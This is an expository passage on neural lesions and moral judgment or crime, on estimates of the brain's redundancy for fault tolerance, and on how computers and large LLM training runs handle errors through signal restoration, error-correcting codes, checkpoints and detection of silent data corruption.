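In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested whether such damage also changes what people consider right. They studied six patients who had suffered ventromedial damage on both sides as adults, and compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage to other parts of the brain. The six had IQs between 84 and 143. None had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures. According to their families, five had severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses.

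Everyone answered 50 questions about imaginary situations. The groups gave similar answers to the 18 questions with no moral content and the 11 about harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 involved harming someone directly, for instance by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Eight of those 21 were easy, and all six patients rejected the harmful action every time, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

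The difference appeared in the 13 hard cases, where direct harm to one person would save several others. The patients' odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of patients with damage elsewhere. If healthy people approved 30% of the time, odds 4.7 times as high would mean approval about 67% of the time.

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favor of saving lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that normally settles a conflict between them. That fits the easy cases, where the rules don't conflict. The patients' answers don't make them immoral, since many philosophers would also sacrifice one person to save five. In a separate experiment, patients with ventromedial damage often turned down unfair offers of money, apparently out of anger, in a game where refusing left them with nothing, so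 such patients aren't coldly rational in general.

With only six patients, the difference from healthy people was just at the edge of statistical significance. But *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine more studies that have since found the same pattern in people with ventromedial damage, frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* notes some exceptions, in which patients made ordinary choices but gave less mature reasons for them.

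Damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, can shift moral judgments in the opposite direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and they showed more emotional arousal. Moral judgment therefore depends on several regions, and losing one can change how much the others influence it.

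All these studies asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. They don't show what the patients would actually do.

### Damage in infancy

Young brains often recover well from damage, so early injury is a good test of whether other regions can take over. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and the other had had surgery for a tumor. Both seemed to recover quickly. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and as adults they scored normally on tests of general knowledge, memory and language.

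They behaved much worse than EVR. The woman stole from her family, lied constantly and was arrested several times, and the man ran up large debts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed remorse, and both failed the gambling task. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about hypothetical moral problems, thinking mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. They may never have learned the social rules that other patients remember but fail to apply.

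Children who lose the entire left half of the cortex at a similar age usually have milder problems with language than these two had with conduct. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites other studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral ones. The brain seems better able to relocate language than to rebuild whatever these two lost. Still, the Iowa group knew of only two other recorded cases of such early damage, and children who recovered fully may be missing from the record because they would have had little reason to see a neurologist.

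The same group had also studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood. Those patients generally didn't steal or attack people, and they usually harmed themselves more than anyone else.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that kill neurons mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes. In the behavioral variant, changes in personality and conduct come first. In the semantic variant, people lose the meanings of words. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of "criminal risk behavior" in people with these and other brain diseases.

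| Disease | People studied | Average share with criminal risk behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia | 339 | 53% |
| Semantic variant | 191 | 35% |
| Vascular or mixed dementia | 227 | 17% |
| Huntington's disease | 312 | 16% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 223,169 | 12% |
| Parkinson's and related diseases | 10,727 | 6% |

These numbers include traffic violations and urinating in public, and most of the offenses were minor. The percentages are hard to compare across diseases because some studies used police records and others used medical files. But in studies that applied the same method to both diseases, the odds of such behavior were still about eight times as high in the behavioral variant as in Alzheimer's.

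A study of patients diagnosed postmortem found the same pattern. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, examined 220 Swedish cases. The review *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports that 42% of the patients with frontotemporal dementia in this study had shown criminal behavior, compared with 15% of those with Alzheimer's.

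Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia both destroy large numbers of neurons, so their different effects on conduct probably depend on where the neurons die. Both diseases progress over years, which gives circuits time to adjust, yet conduct can fail early in frontotemporal dementia. In a Finnish register of about 90,000 people with dementia, those with the frontotemporal form were already offending at a higher rate than the general population during the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, offenses fell by up to half. Closer supervision and the loss of abilities needed to offend may explain some of that drop.

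### Lesions that preceded a crime

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. They found 17 clear cases. Fifteen had no history of crime before the lesion, and two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the crimes were violent.

No single region was damaged in every case. Nine of the lesions were in the middle or lower part of the frontal lobes, six were in the temporal lobes and two were elsewhere. At least seven did not touch the ventromedial region or the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex.

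Darby and colleagues proposed that the lesions all disturbed one network. They used resting brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions' activity normally rises and falls with activity at each lesion site. All 17 sites were linked in this way to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. The network resembled the regions that become active when healthy people make moral decisions. Another 23 cases, in which it was less clear that the lesion came before the crime, showed nearly the same pattern of links.

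This method, called lesion network mapping, has since come under serious criticism. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that its basic version amounts to adding up rows of a single table:

$$\text{map}(r) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{|m_s|} \sum_{i \in m_s} C_{i,r}$$

Here *C* is the table of link strengths between every pair of brain regions in healthy people, *S* is the number of patients, *m_s* is the set of regions that patient *s*'s lesion covers, |*m_s*| is the number of those regions, and *r* is the region whose value the map shows. With many lesions in different places, the sum mostly reflects which regions have strong links to everything else. For several disorders, van den Heuvel and colleagues shuffled the lesions randomly around the brain and got maps that correlated with the originals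 at 0.73 to 0.95.

Darby and colleagues did compare their map with maps of 63 lesions that caused other problems, which should remove some of the features that all such maps share. Even so, their map is weaker evidence for a special network than it first appeared. *The origins of evil*, which analyzed the same 17 lesions with a different method, found only weak overlap between the lesions' individual maps.

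*Study finds link between brain injury and criminal behavior* (Kelley, 2025) describes a comparison of 17 people who had begun offending after a brain injury with 706 people whose lesions caused other symptoms. The offenders' injuries most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that connects the amygdala, which is important for emotion, to the orbitofrontal cortex. If this bundle matters as much as the result suggests, damage to it could disrupt conduct even when the regions at both ends are intact.

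### Most injured people don't offend

Darby and colleagues cite studies in which violence or crime followed about 9% of traumatic brain injuries and 14% of frontal lobe injuries. Even these figures overstate the effect of the damage, because some of those people would have offended anyway. Upbringing, genes and earlier personality also affect whether someone offends.

Collections of published cases can't show how often a lesion leads to crime. As an expert told the Science Media Centre in response to Darby's paper, doctors tend to write up a case only when they see a link. The many people who have similar lesions but live ordinary lives don't appear in the literature.

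Much of a patient's moral knowledge also tends to survive. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with local orbitofrontal damage still know social norms and conventions. They have more trouble changing course when a once-rewarding choice starts to bring losses, even though they understand the rules of the task. People injured as adults seem to lose the ability to act on their values more than the values themselves.

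### Why spare neurons don't protect against a local lesion

Unlike these lesions, the scattered cell loss of healthy aging leaves every region enough neurons that the survivors can probably compensate. Extra neurons in the ventromedial region would make it more tolerant of scattered loss, but a large enough tumor would destroy them too. Protection against a local lesion requires a second system elsewhere, with its own connections to the rest of the brain. The two hemispheres may provide part of this protection. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 61 cases of new aggression after a brain lesion and found damage on both sides in 25. They suggest that in some circuits the damage may have to be greater before behavior changes. But in 36 cases damage on one side was enough, so any backup is incomplete.

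The two ventromedial regions also lie close together, on either side of the brain's midline, so one cause can destroy both. In the moral judgment study, an artery that runs between the hemispheres had burst in four of the six patients, and the other two had undergone surgery for a tumor. A nearby copy offers little protection against correlated failures like these.

These cases show that protection against scattered loss need not extend to a localized system on which conduct depends. The cells and energy needed to protect against scattered loss are therefore a poor guide to what protecting such a system would take. The cases don't prove that the brain protects conduct less well than other abilities, because local damage can be just as disabling to movement, speech or sight.

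## How much of the brain is there for fault tolerance

The extra neurons that protect a brain against scattered cell loss take up space and use energy. Some researchers have argued that this overhead is very large, perhaps half the brain or more. Others reply that these neurons have other uses, and that fault tolerance is mostly a side benefit.

### Glassman's estimate

In 1987 Robert Glassman applied reliability theory, the mathematics that engineers use to predict equipment failures, to the human brain. *Training redundant artificial neural networks* (Medler and Dawson, 1994) reports his result that, even on the most conservative estimate, the brain is at least twice as large as short-term survival requires. A brain half the size would work at first, but it would be more vulnerable when parts failed.

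The argument treats the brain as *n* subsystems that must all keep working. If each one fails independently at a constant rate *λ* per year, the chance that it still works after *T* years is e^(−*λT*). The chance that all of them still work is e^(−*nλT*). The number of subsystems and the lifespan both appear in the exponent, so a long-lived brain with many essential parts will almost certainly fail unless its parts are extraordinarily reliable or have backups. If each subsystem has *k* copies and needs only one of them, the chance that the whole brain keeps working becomes

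$$R = \left[1 - \left(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\right)^k\right]^n$$

The smallest backup this formula allows is a second copy of everything, which doubles the tissue. A factor of two is therefore hard to avoid in this kind of model once most subsystems need some protection. Glassman found that the factor of two held over a broad range of assumptions about lifespan and the number of neurons or subsystems.

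In his models, backing up the smallest units, such as single neurons, also worked best. Suppose a brain has 1,000 essential parts and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a lifetime. With two complete brains, at least one would stay fully intact 60% of the time. Duplicating each part separately takes the same 2,000 parts but succeeds 99.9% of the time, because the brain fails only if both copies of the same part fail.

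The assumptions are questionable. Nobody knows the failure rate of a neural subsystem, failures aren't always independent, and a brain can lose some abilities and survive. But the assumption that most affects the overhead is that each spare can replace only one particular part.

### Dedicated copies and shared spares

Suppose a brain has 1,000 subsystems and each has a 10% chance of failing over a lifetime. Without spares, the chance that all 1,000 survive is 0.9^1000, or about 2 in 10^46. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Glassman's.

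With dedicated copies, a function is lost only when all its copies fail. The chance of losing no function is 37% with three copies of each subsystem, 90% with four, and 99% with five. With five copies, the brain needs 5,000 units to do the work of 1,000.

Now suppose any unit can do any job, so the brain needs only 1,000 survivors of any kind. If it starts with 1,140 units, about 1,026 survive on average, give or take 10. Fewer than 1,000 survive less than 1% of the time. The same protection now takes 14% more units instead of 400% more.

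Sharing doesn't have to extend across the whole brain to be worthwhile:

| Which units a spare can replace | Units needed for a 99% chance of losing no function |
|---|---|
| One particular unit | 5,000 |
| Any unit in its group of 10 | 1,800 |
| Any unit in its group of 100 | 1,240 |
| Any unit at all | 1,140 |

The gap between dedicated and shared backup widens as the system grows. With a million subsystems, dedicated backup needs eight copies of each, while a shared pool needs only about 11% more units, just enough to replace the tenth that die.

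The small loss of neurons with age is a problem for any large estimate of the overhead for cell death. Even by the high Danish figure, people lose 9.5% of their neocortical neurons over adult life. If neurons could replace one another within large groups, a brain could cover that loss by starting with only about a tenth more. Doubling the brain to survive ordinary aging makes sense only if most backups are dedicated or the groups that share spares are very small.

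Real circuits seem to be somewhere in between. When Noda and colleagues destroyed sound-responsive neurons in mice, previously unresponsive cells nearby took over, which looks like a local pool of spares. Sharing spares saves cells but takes more connections or time, because a spare that can replace any of 1,000 units must either already have access to the inputs and targets of all of them or form the right connections after a failure.

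### People with much less brain tissue

Some people live normally with far less brain tissue than usual, which seems to support Glassman. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in cavities inside the brain and presses the tissue against the skull. Medler and Dawson cite a review of 279 adults who developed the condition in their first year of life. The review found normal psychological functioning, even though some had less than half the normal mass of brain tissue.

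Forsdyke (2014), in *Long-term memory*, recounts more extreme cases from the British pediatrician John Lorber, who studied about 600 people with enlarged ventricles. In 60 of them, fluid filled 95% of the skull, yet half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. His brain tissue was about a millimeter thick where 4.5 centimeters is normal. (Forsdyke takes such cases as a reason to consider whether memories could be stored outside the brain, but they are very weak evidence for that.)

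Lorber's reports met much skepticism, although French and Brazilian doctors have since described similar patients. The main difficulty is that a scan measures tissue volume, not the number of neurons. Slow pressure may squeeze and stretch the tissue while leaving many cells alive, and nobody has examined such a brain under the microscope after death. Outcomes also vary widely. The Brazilian team compared two patients with equally enlarged ventricles, one healthy and the other severely impaired since childhood.

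Alzheimer's disease also suggests that the brain has spare capacity. According to *Lower functional hippocampal redundancy in mild cognitive impairment*, the disease is up to three times as common in autopsies as in diagnoses of living patients. Many people evidently tolerate a good deal of damage without clear symptoms. Researchers call this "reserve", but *Investigating dynamic brain functional redundancy as a mechanism of cognitive reserve* notes that they often measure it indirectly, using factors such as education and occupation. Better-educated people may have more spare neurons or just more ways of solving a problem.

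### Counting the brain's operations

The other argument for a large overhead starts from noise instead of cell death. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers) a computer would have to do per second to match the brain.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 operations per event, that is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Working out when 10^11 neurons should fire adds a similar range. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

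These figures are based on the assumption that every synapse does separate useful work. If a group of neurons all represent the same quantity so that their noise averages out, a computer could store that quantity once. Carlsmith concluded that the true requirement might then be much smaller, and said he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time. He cited evidence that just ten or so variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

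Accounting for redundancy could greatly lower estimates of how much computation the brain does. Suppose 100 neurons represent one variable, another 100 represent a second, and every neuron in one group connects to every neuron in the other. Then 10,000 synapses do the work of one connection. If the whole brain were built this way, an estimate of 10^15 operations per second would fall to 10^11. Real neurons connect to only some of their neighbors, so the reduction at synapses would be smaller. Also, ten variables may be enough to describe a network during one simple task, but not everything it can do.

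Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, described the same idea to Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* records him as saying "Synapses are noisy, and silicon isn't". On this view, a very large group of neurons often stands for one variable, probably because one noisy cell alone would be too unreliable. Meister therefore expected computers to need less power than scaling up from known neural circuits would suggest. This was an expert's judgment, and he didn't estimate how much less.

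Noise is also only one reason why a brain might have more parts than an engineer would use. Carlsmith lists several constraints on evolution that apply much less to engineers:

- The brain has to fit inside a skull.
- It has a small energy supply.
- It has to grow and maintain itself.
- The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome.
- Its parts are slow and unreliable.
- Evolution can't scrap the design and start again.

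Only unreliable parts directly require fault tolerance, but other constraints on the brain can produce what looks like redundancy. The genome, for example, holds at most about a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify 10^14 synapses individually. One way to build a large brain from such short instructions is to repeat a similar circuit many times, and the repetition would look like redundancy even if the neurons were perfectly reliable.

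A computer chip also shows that a large gap between the activity of a system's parts and its useful output is not, by itself, evidence of redundancy. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith discusses, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per switch would give 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but the chip's actual capacity is about 10^14, or 200,000 times less. It takes many transistors to multiply two numbers, so the gap doesn't mean that most of them are spares.

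### Other uses for extra neurons

Extra neurons can improve a brain even if none of its cells ever dies, for example by making its timing more precise. William Calvin suggested in 1983 that early humans needed many timing neurons to throw accurately, because doubling the distance to a target requires timing eight times as precise. If the neurons' errors are independent, achieving that improvement by averaging takes 64 times as many neurons. The death of a few would then do little harm, even though the extra neurons were there for precision.

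Medler and Dawson describe Nicholas Swindale's 1986 proposal that several crude, redundant mechanisms working in parallel are easier to evolve than one especially good mechanism.

The brain may also have redundancy because it helps learning. Medler and Dawson trained small artificial networks to guide a simulated robot arm. In some, they replicated the working layers five times and let the network learn how to combine the copies. The average error was 0.36 for the replicated networks and 0.89 for the ordinary ones. On a harder problem, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the replicated networks always learned the task, while some ordinary ones never did. No part of any network failed, so fault tolerance can't explain the benefit. But the replicated networks also had more adjustable weights, so some of the improvement may have come from size alone.

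A model of the motor cortex separates these effects better. In *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy*, learning was faster when the gap between the number of neurons and the number of task constraints was larger. Adding neurons didn't help if the constraints increased too.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, made a related suggestion to Carlsmith. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, the brain may have so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a good solution while learning. After the brain has learned, a much smaller system might be able to reproduce what it does. Such a brain would look highly redundant if it were damaged in adulthood, but it could not have learned as well with fewer neurons.

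If these explanations are right, little of the brain's size may be there for fault tolerance alone. The only overhead would be neurons that add nothing to precision, capacity or learning while their neighbors are alive.

### Would evolution keep idle tissue?

Even a silent neuron uses energy to hold its resting voltage, so natural selection should tend to remove neurons that do nothing useful. Birds that store food and have to remember where they put it have a relatively larger hippocampus than birds that don't, which suggests that the size of a brain region depends on how much a species needs it.

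Carlsmith applied this reasoning to the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. But the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and people without one often have trouble with movement. Carlsmith thought it would be very surprising if large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy were strictly unnecessary, and expected that someone could devise tasks that need most of the brain.

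Medler and Dawson report a further objection to the idea that evolution gave the brain spare capacity. For most of human history, people rarely survived brain damage, so it would have created little selection for such capacity. This objection is strong for large injuries but weaker for the slow loss of single neurons, which may affect everyone who lives long enough.

Comparisons between species could show whether evolution reduces redundancy in the brain. According to New Savanna's *back up circuits in brain* (2020), a team including Frank Yeh found three backup pathways among the fibers that connect the two hemispheres, all substantially smaller in humans than in monkeys. Yeh suggested that human brains may have given up some redundancy for efficiency. The finding concerns only these fibers, so it doesn't show that humans have fewer spare neurons.

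### Spare patterns of activity

A brain may have spare patterns of activity as well as spare cells. Suppose a cursor moves right at a speed equal to one neuron's firing rate minus another's. Rates of 10 and 0 spikes a second move it as fast as 50 and 40, but use far fewer spikes. If brains pick patterns with fewer spikes whenever several would work, redundancy could offset part of its own overhead.

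Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, tested this in three monkeys. They recorded 85 to 94 neural units (signals from one or a few neurons each) in the primary motor cortex, and a computer converted the activity into cursor movement. Because the researchers had designed the conversion, they knew which patterns of activity would move the cursor the same way. They described the activity shared across the units with ten numbers. Two combinations of these numbers controlled the cursor, and eight other independent combinations had no effect on it.

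The monkeys learned one conversion and then another in the same session. For each of six hypotheses, Hennig and colleagues used activity from the first conversion to predict how the eight irrelevant dimensions would behave under the second. An error of 0% would mean a perfect match with the recorded distributions, and 100% a complete mismatch.

| Hypothesis | Average error over 42 sessions |
|---|---|
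| The brain uses the fewest spikes that will move the cursor | 73% |
| Every feasible pattern is equally likely | 57% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 31% |
| Irrelevant activity varies as before, whatever the cursor does | 24% |
| The brain reuses its old pattern for each direction and corrects only what moves the cursor | 17% |
| Irrelevant activity keeps its old link to the activity that moves the cursor | 13% |

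The last hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions. Its error was close to the roughly 7% that even a perfect hypothesis would have had with the amount of data available. When the monkeys produced a particular cursor movement, the activity that had no effect on the cursor also changed. They did not vary this irrelevant activity freely or choose the patterns with the fewest spikes.

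The experiment counts against the idea that the brain routinely uses spare patterns to save spikes. It also suggests that those patterns aren't as spare as they look, because the brain can't easily use them for another job while moving the cursor. However, the monkeys had only an hour or two with each new conversion, and Hennig and colleagues note that longer practice might loosen the constraints. The brain can also save energy without changing its firing rates, as the food-restricted mice did by weakening their synapses. Because no neurons died, the experiment doesn't show whether the spare patterns would help a damaged circuit recover.

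### What the data can't separate

The same neurons provide both precision and protection against loss, so there is no meaningful way to say what share of them is for fault tolerance. A group large enough to average out its noise also loses little precision when a few of its neurons die. An observer can't tell from this tolerance whether the neurons are there for precision, for backup or for both.

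A more answerable question is how many neurons the brain could do without if its parts never failed. Answering it would require comparing real brains with equally capable ones built from reliable neurons, which don't exist. Simulations can make the comparison, but the results depend on assumptions about noise, wiring and what the circuit is supposed to do.

Removing neurons from a living brain doesn't show how many of them were there for fault tolerance. A patient who does well on an IQ test may have lost an ability that the test doesn't measure, and an adult who manages with fewer neurons may have needed all of them as a child. Counting components doesn't answer the question either, because a brain with more of one component may have spares or may be doing the same job in another way (the degeneracy that Mizusaki and O'Donnell describe).

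The evidence is consistent with anything from a modest overhead to a very large one. Compensating for ordinary neuron death might take only about a tenth more neurons if they can share the work, but at least twice as many in total if each one needs its own backup. Compensating for noise could take even more, but no one has measured how many of the brain's neurons are there only because others are unreliable.

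## How digital computers buy reliability

A computer chip has billions of transistors and few spares, and one wrong signal can spoil a calculation. The chip still works because each logic gate, a small group of transistors, strips most of the noise from its input before passing the signal on.

### Restoring the signal

A chip represents a 0 as a voltage near zero and a 1 as a voltage near the supply voltage. Suppose the supply is 1 volt, and a gate treats anything below 0.4 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.6 volts as a 1. If noise raises a 0 to 0.1 volts, the gate responds almost exactly as it would to a perfect 0, and its output is again close to 0 or 1 volt. Engineers call this signal restoration. A single transistor gate can do it, whereas von Neumann's multiplexed machines needed thousands of gates to restore one signal.

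Without restoration, noise builds up. If a hundred stages in a row each pass on the voltage they receive and add random noise of about 0.04 volts, the final voltage is typically off by 0.4 volts, and a 0 is hard to tell from a 1. With restoration, an error occurs only if the noise at a single stage reaches 0.4 volts, ten times its typical size. If the noise follows a bell curve, that happens about once in 10^23 switchings. A chip with 10^19 switchings a second would then make an error roughly every four hours.

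Raising the supply voltage by 20% widens the margin to twelve times the typical noise, and the same chip would err once in nearly two million years. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so this takes 44% more energy. These numbers are invented, and real chips also fail for reasons other than this kind of noise. But they show how a modest increase in energy makes digital errors billions of times rarer.

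Stored bits need restoring too. Main memory holds each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so circuits read and rewrite every cell many times a second.

### Why programs break anyway

Restoration removes only noise that is too small to flip a bit. Once a bit has flipped, the gates restore the wrong value as reliably as they would the right one.

*Bit Flip* (Distler, 2007) describes how the software behind a blog suddenly stopped working. In one program file, a ">" had turned into a "?". Computers store these characters as 00111110 and 00111111, so a single bit had changed. The file's modification date had not changed, and there was no sign of an intruder.

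Memory addresses are just as vulnerable to flipped bits. Flipping the bit worth 2^40 moves an address by about a trillion places, almost certainly to memory that the program doesn't own. As Cloudflare's *However improbable* explains, the processor then signals a fault to the operating system, which normally ends the program. Flipping the lowest bit moves the address by only one place, and the program carries on with the wrong data.

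Nearly every pattern of bits is a valid address, so a wrong address looks like a correct one. Error-correcting codes deal with this by adding bits so that most patterns become invalid.

### Error-correcting memory

The classic code protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the positions 1 to 7, put the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4, and put the data, here 1011, in the rest. Then define three overlapping groups:

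- Group A, worth 1, contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group B, worth 2, contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group C, worth 4, contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The memory circuit sets each check bit so that its group has an even number of 1s. Now suppose the bit in position 6 flips:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
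| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the circuit reads the bits back, group A still has two 1s, but group B has three and group C has one. The groups with odd counts are worth 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so the circuit flips the bit in position 6 back. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

The code can't correct two errors. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups A and C fail, the total is 5, and the circuit flips bit 5, which was correct. An eighth bit prevents this by making the number of 1s in the whole word even. One flip makes that number odd, and the circuit repairs the flipped bit. Two flips leave it even while some groups fail, so the circuit reports an error that it can't fix.

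Four check bits for four data bits is an overhead of 100%, but the number of check bits grows slowly as words get longer. With *r* group checks there are 2^*r* possible outcomes, and the code needs a distinct outcome for an error in each position, plus one for "no error". Seven checks give 128 outcomes, enough to cover 64 data bits and the seven check bits. The extra bit that checks the whole word brings the total to eight.

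| Data bits | Check bits | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 32 | 7 | 21.9% |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 9 | 7.0% |

Server memory usually has eight check bits for every 64 data bits. Longer words would need proportionally fewer check bits but would be more likely to contain two errors, which the code can't correct. Suppose each bit independently has a one in a billion chance of being wrong when read. An unprotected 64-bit word is then wrong about six times in 100 million, while a protected word has two errors about three times in 10^15. The check bits take 12.5% more memory and make uncorrectable errors about 25 million times rarer.

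The assumption that errors are independent matters here as much as it did for von Neumann, because a failing memory chip can corrupt several bits of a word at once, and the code can miss three or more flips entirely. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) identify two other gaps, errors on unprotected communication paths and errors during the computation itself.

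### Checkpoints and restarts

An error-correcting code can't repair a failed processor. Training a large language model uses thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), and they exchange results after every step, so if one fails, the rest have to wait. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU run in which hardware problems occurred almost every week and a single failure meant restarting the whole job.

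The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, engineers replace the broken machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. The K2 team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. This 7% overhead was enough because any spare could replace any server.

Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones mean losing more work at each failure. If saving takes time *C*, the interval between checkpoints is *τ*, failures come every *M* on average and a restart takes *R*, the fraction of time lost is roughly

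$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

because a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2*CM*). With a failure every three hours, ten seconds to save and ten minutes to restart, the best interval is about eight minutes, and the run loses around 10% of its time.

Three hours between interruptions is realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run used 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which also summarizes a three-month record from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. More recent figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which covers a later job at Meta, Llama's developer.

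| Run | GPUs | Trouble | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 95–97% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 44,184 detected failures in three months | 97% |
| Beam | 6,144 | Interruptions throughout a 21.9-day run | 77%, rising to 92% after fixes |

Operators define failures and useful time differently, so only the two Meta runs are easy to compare. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, interruptions fell between them from about 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day.

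Larger runs have more parts that can fail. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour and, with the timings above, would lose over 40% of its time. *SPARe* (2026) simulated a system of that size in which several groups of machines can each do the same piece of work, so training continues when one group fails. In the simulation, availability rose above 90%, but the system did two to three times as much computation.

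### Running everything twice

Running the same calculation on two processors can also catch wrong answers. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a third processor can settle which. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that duplicating and checking a block of logic inside a chip adds more than 100% to that block's area and energy use. Safety-critical systems often accept this overhead, but Mitra and colleagues, writing at Google, consider it too expensive for ordinary data centers.

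A chip can also repeat a calculation, which takes twice the time instead of twice the hardware. Mitra and colleagues say the risk of a permanently defective chip making the same mistake both times isn't a major concern, because the chip's internal state differs between runs.

To save memory, many language model training jobs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the same step. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues use this second calculation to check the first, which reduces the extra computation needed for duplication.

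### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Govindaraju (2021) observes in *Cores that don't count* that most system software relies on faulty processors stopping. Some instead keep running and produce wrong results with no error signal, a failure called silent data corruption. Facebook began investigating such cases in 2018, and by the time *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* was published in 2021, its engineers had found hundreds of processors that corrupted data repeatably.

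Memory codes can't catch errors the processor makes while calculating. If a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory circuit calculates check bits for 13, so the code protects the wrong answer.

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips at Google corrupt data silently, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. About 5,000 per million, including chips that crash or fail in other ways, have defects that manufacturers' tests missed. The industry target is 100 to 500. In Google's tests, a typical chip known to corrupt data gave a wrong output about once in 50 days of checking.

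At those rates, 16,000 processors would include about 16 bad ones and produce a silent error about every three days. Reported rates are somewhat lower, probably because operators remove many bad chips first. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. The later Meta job had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers.

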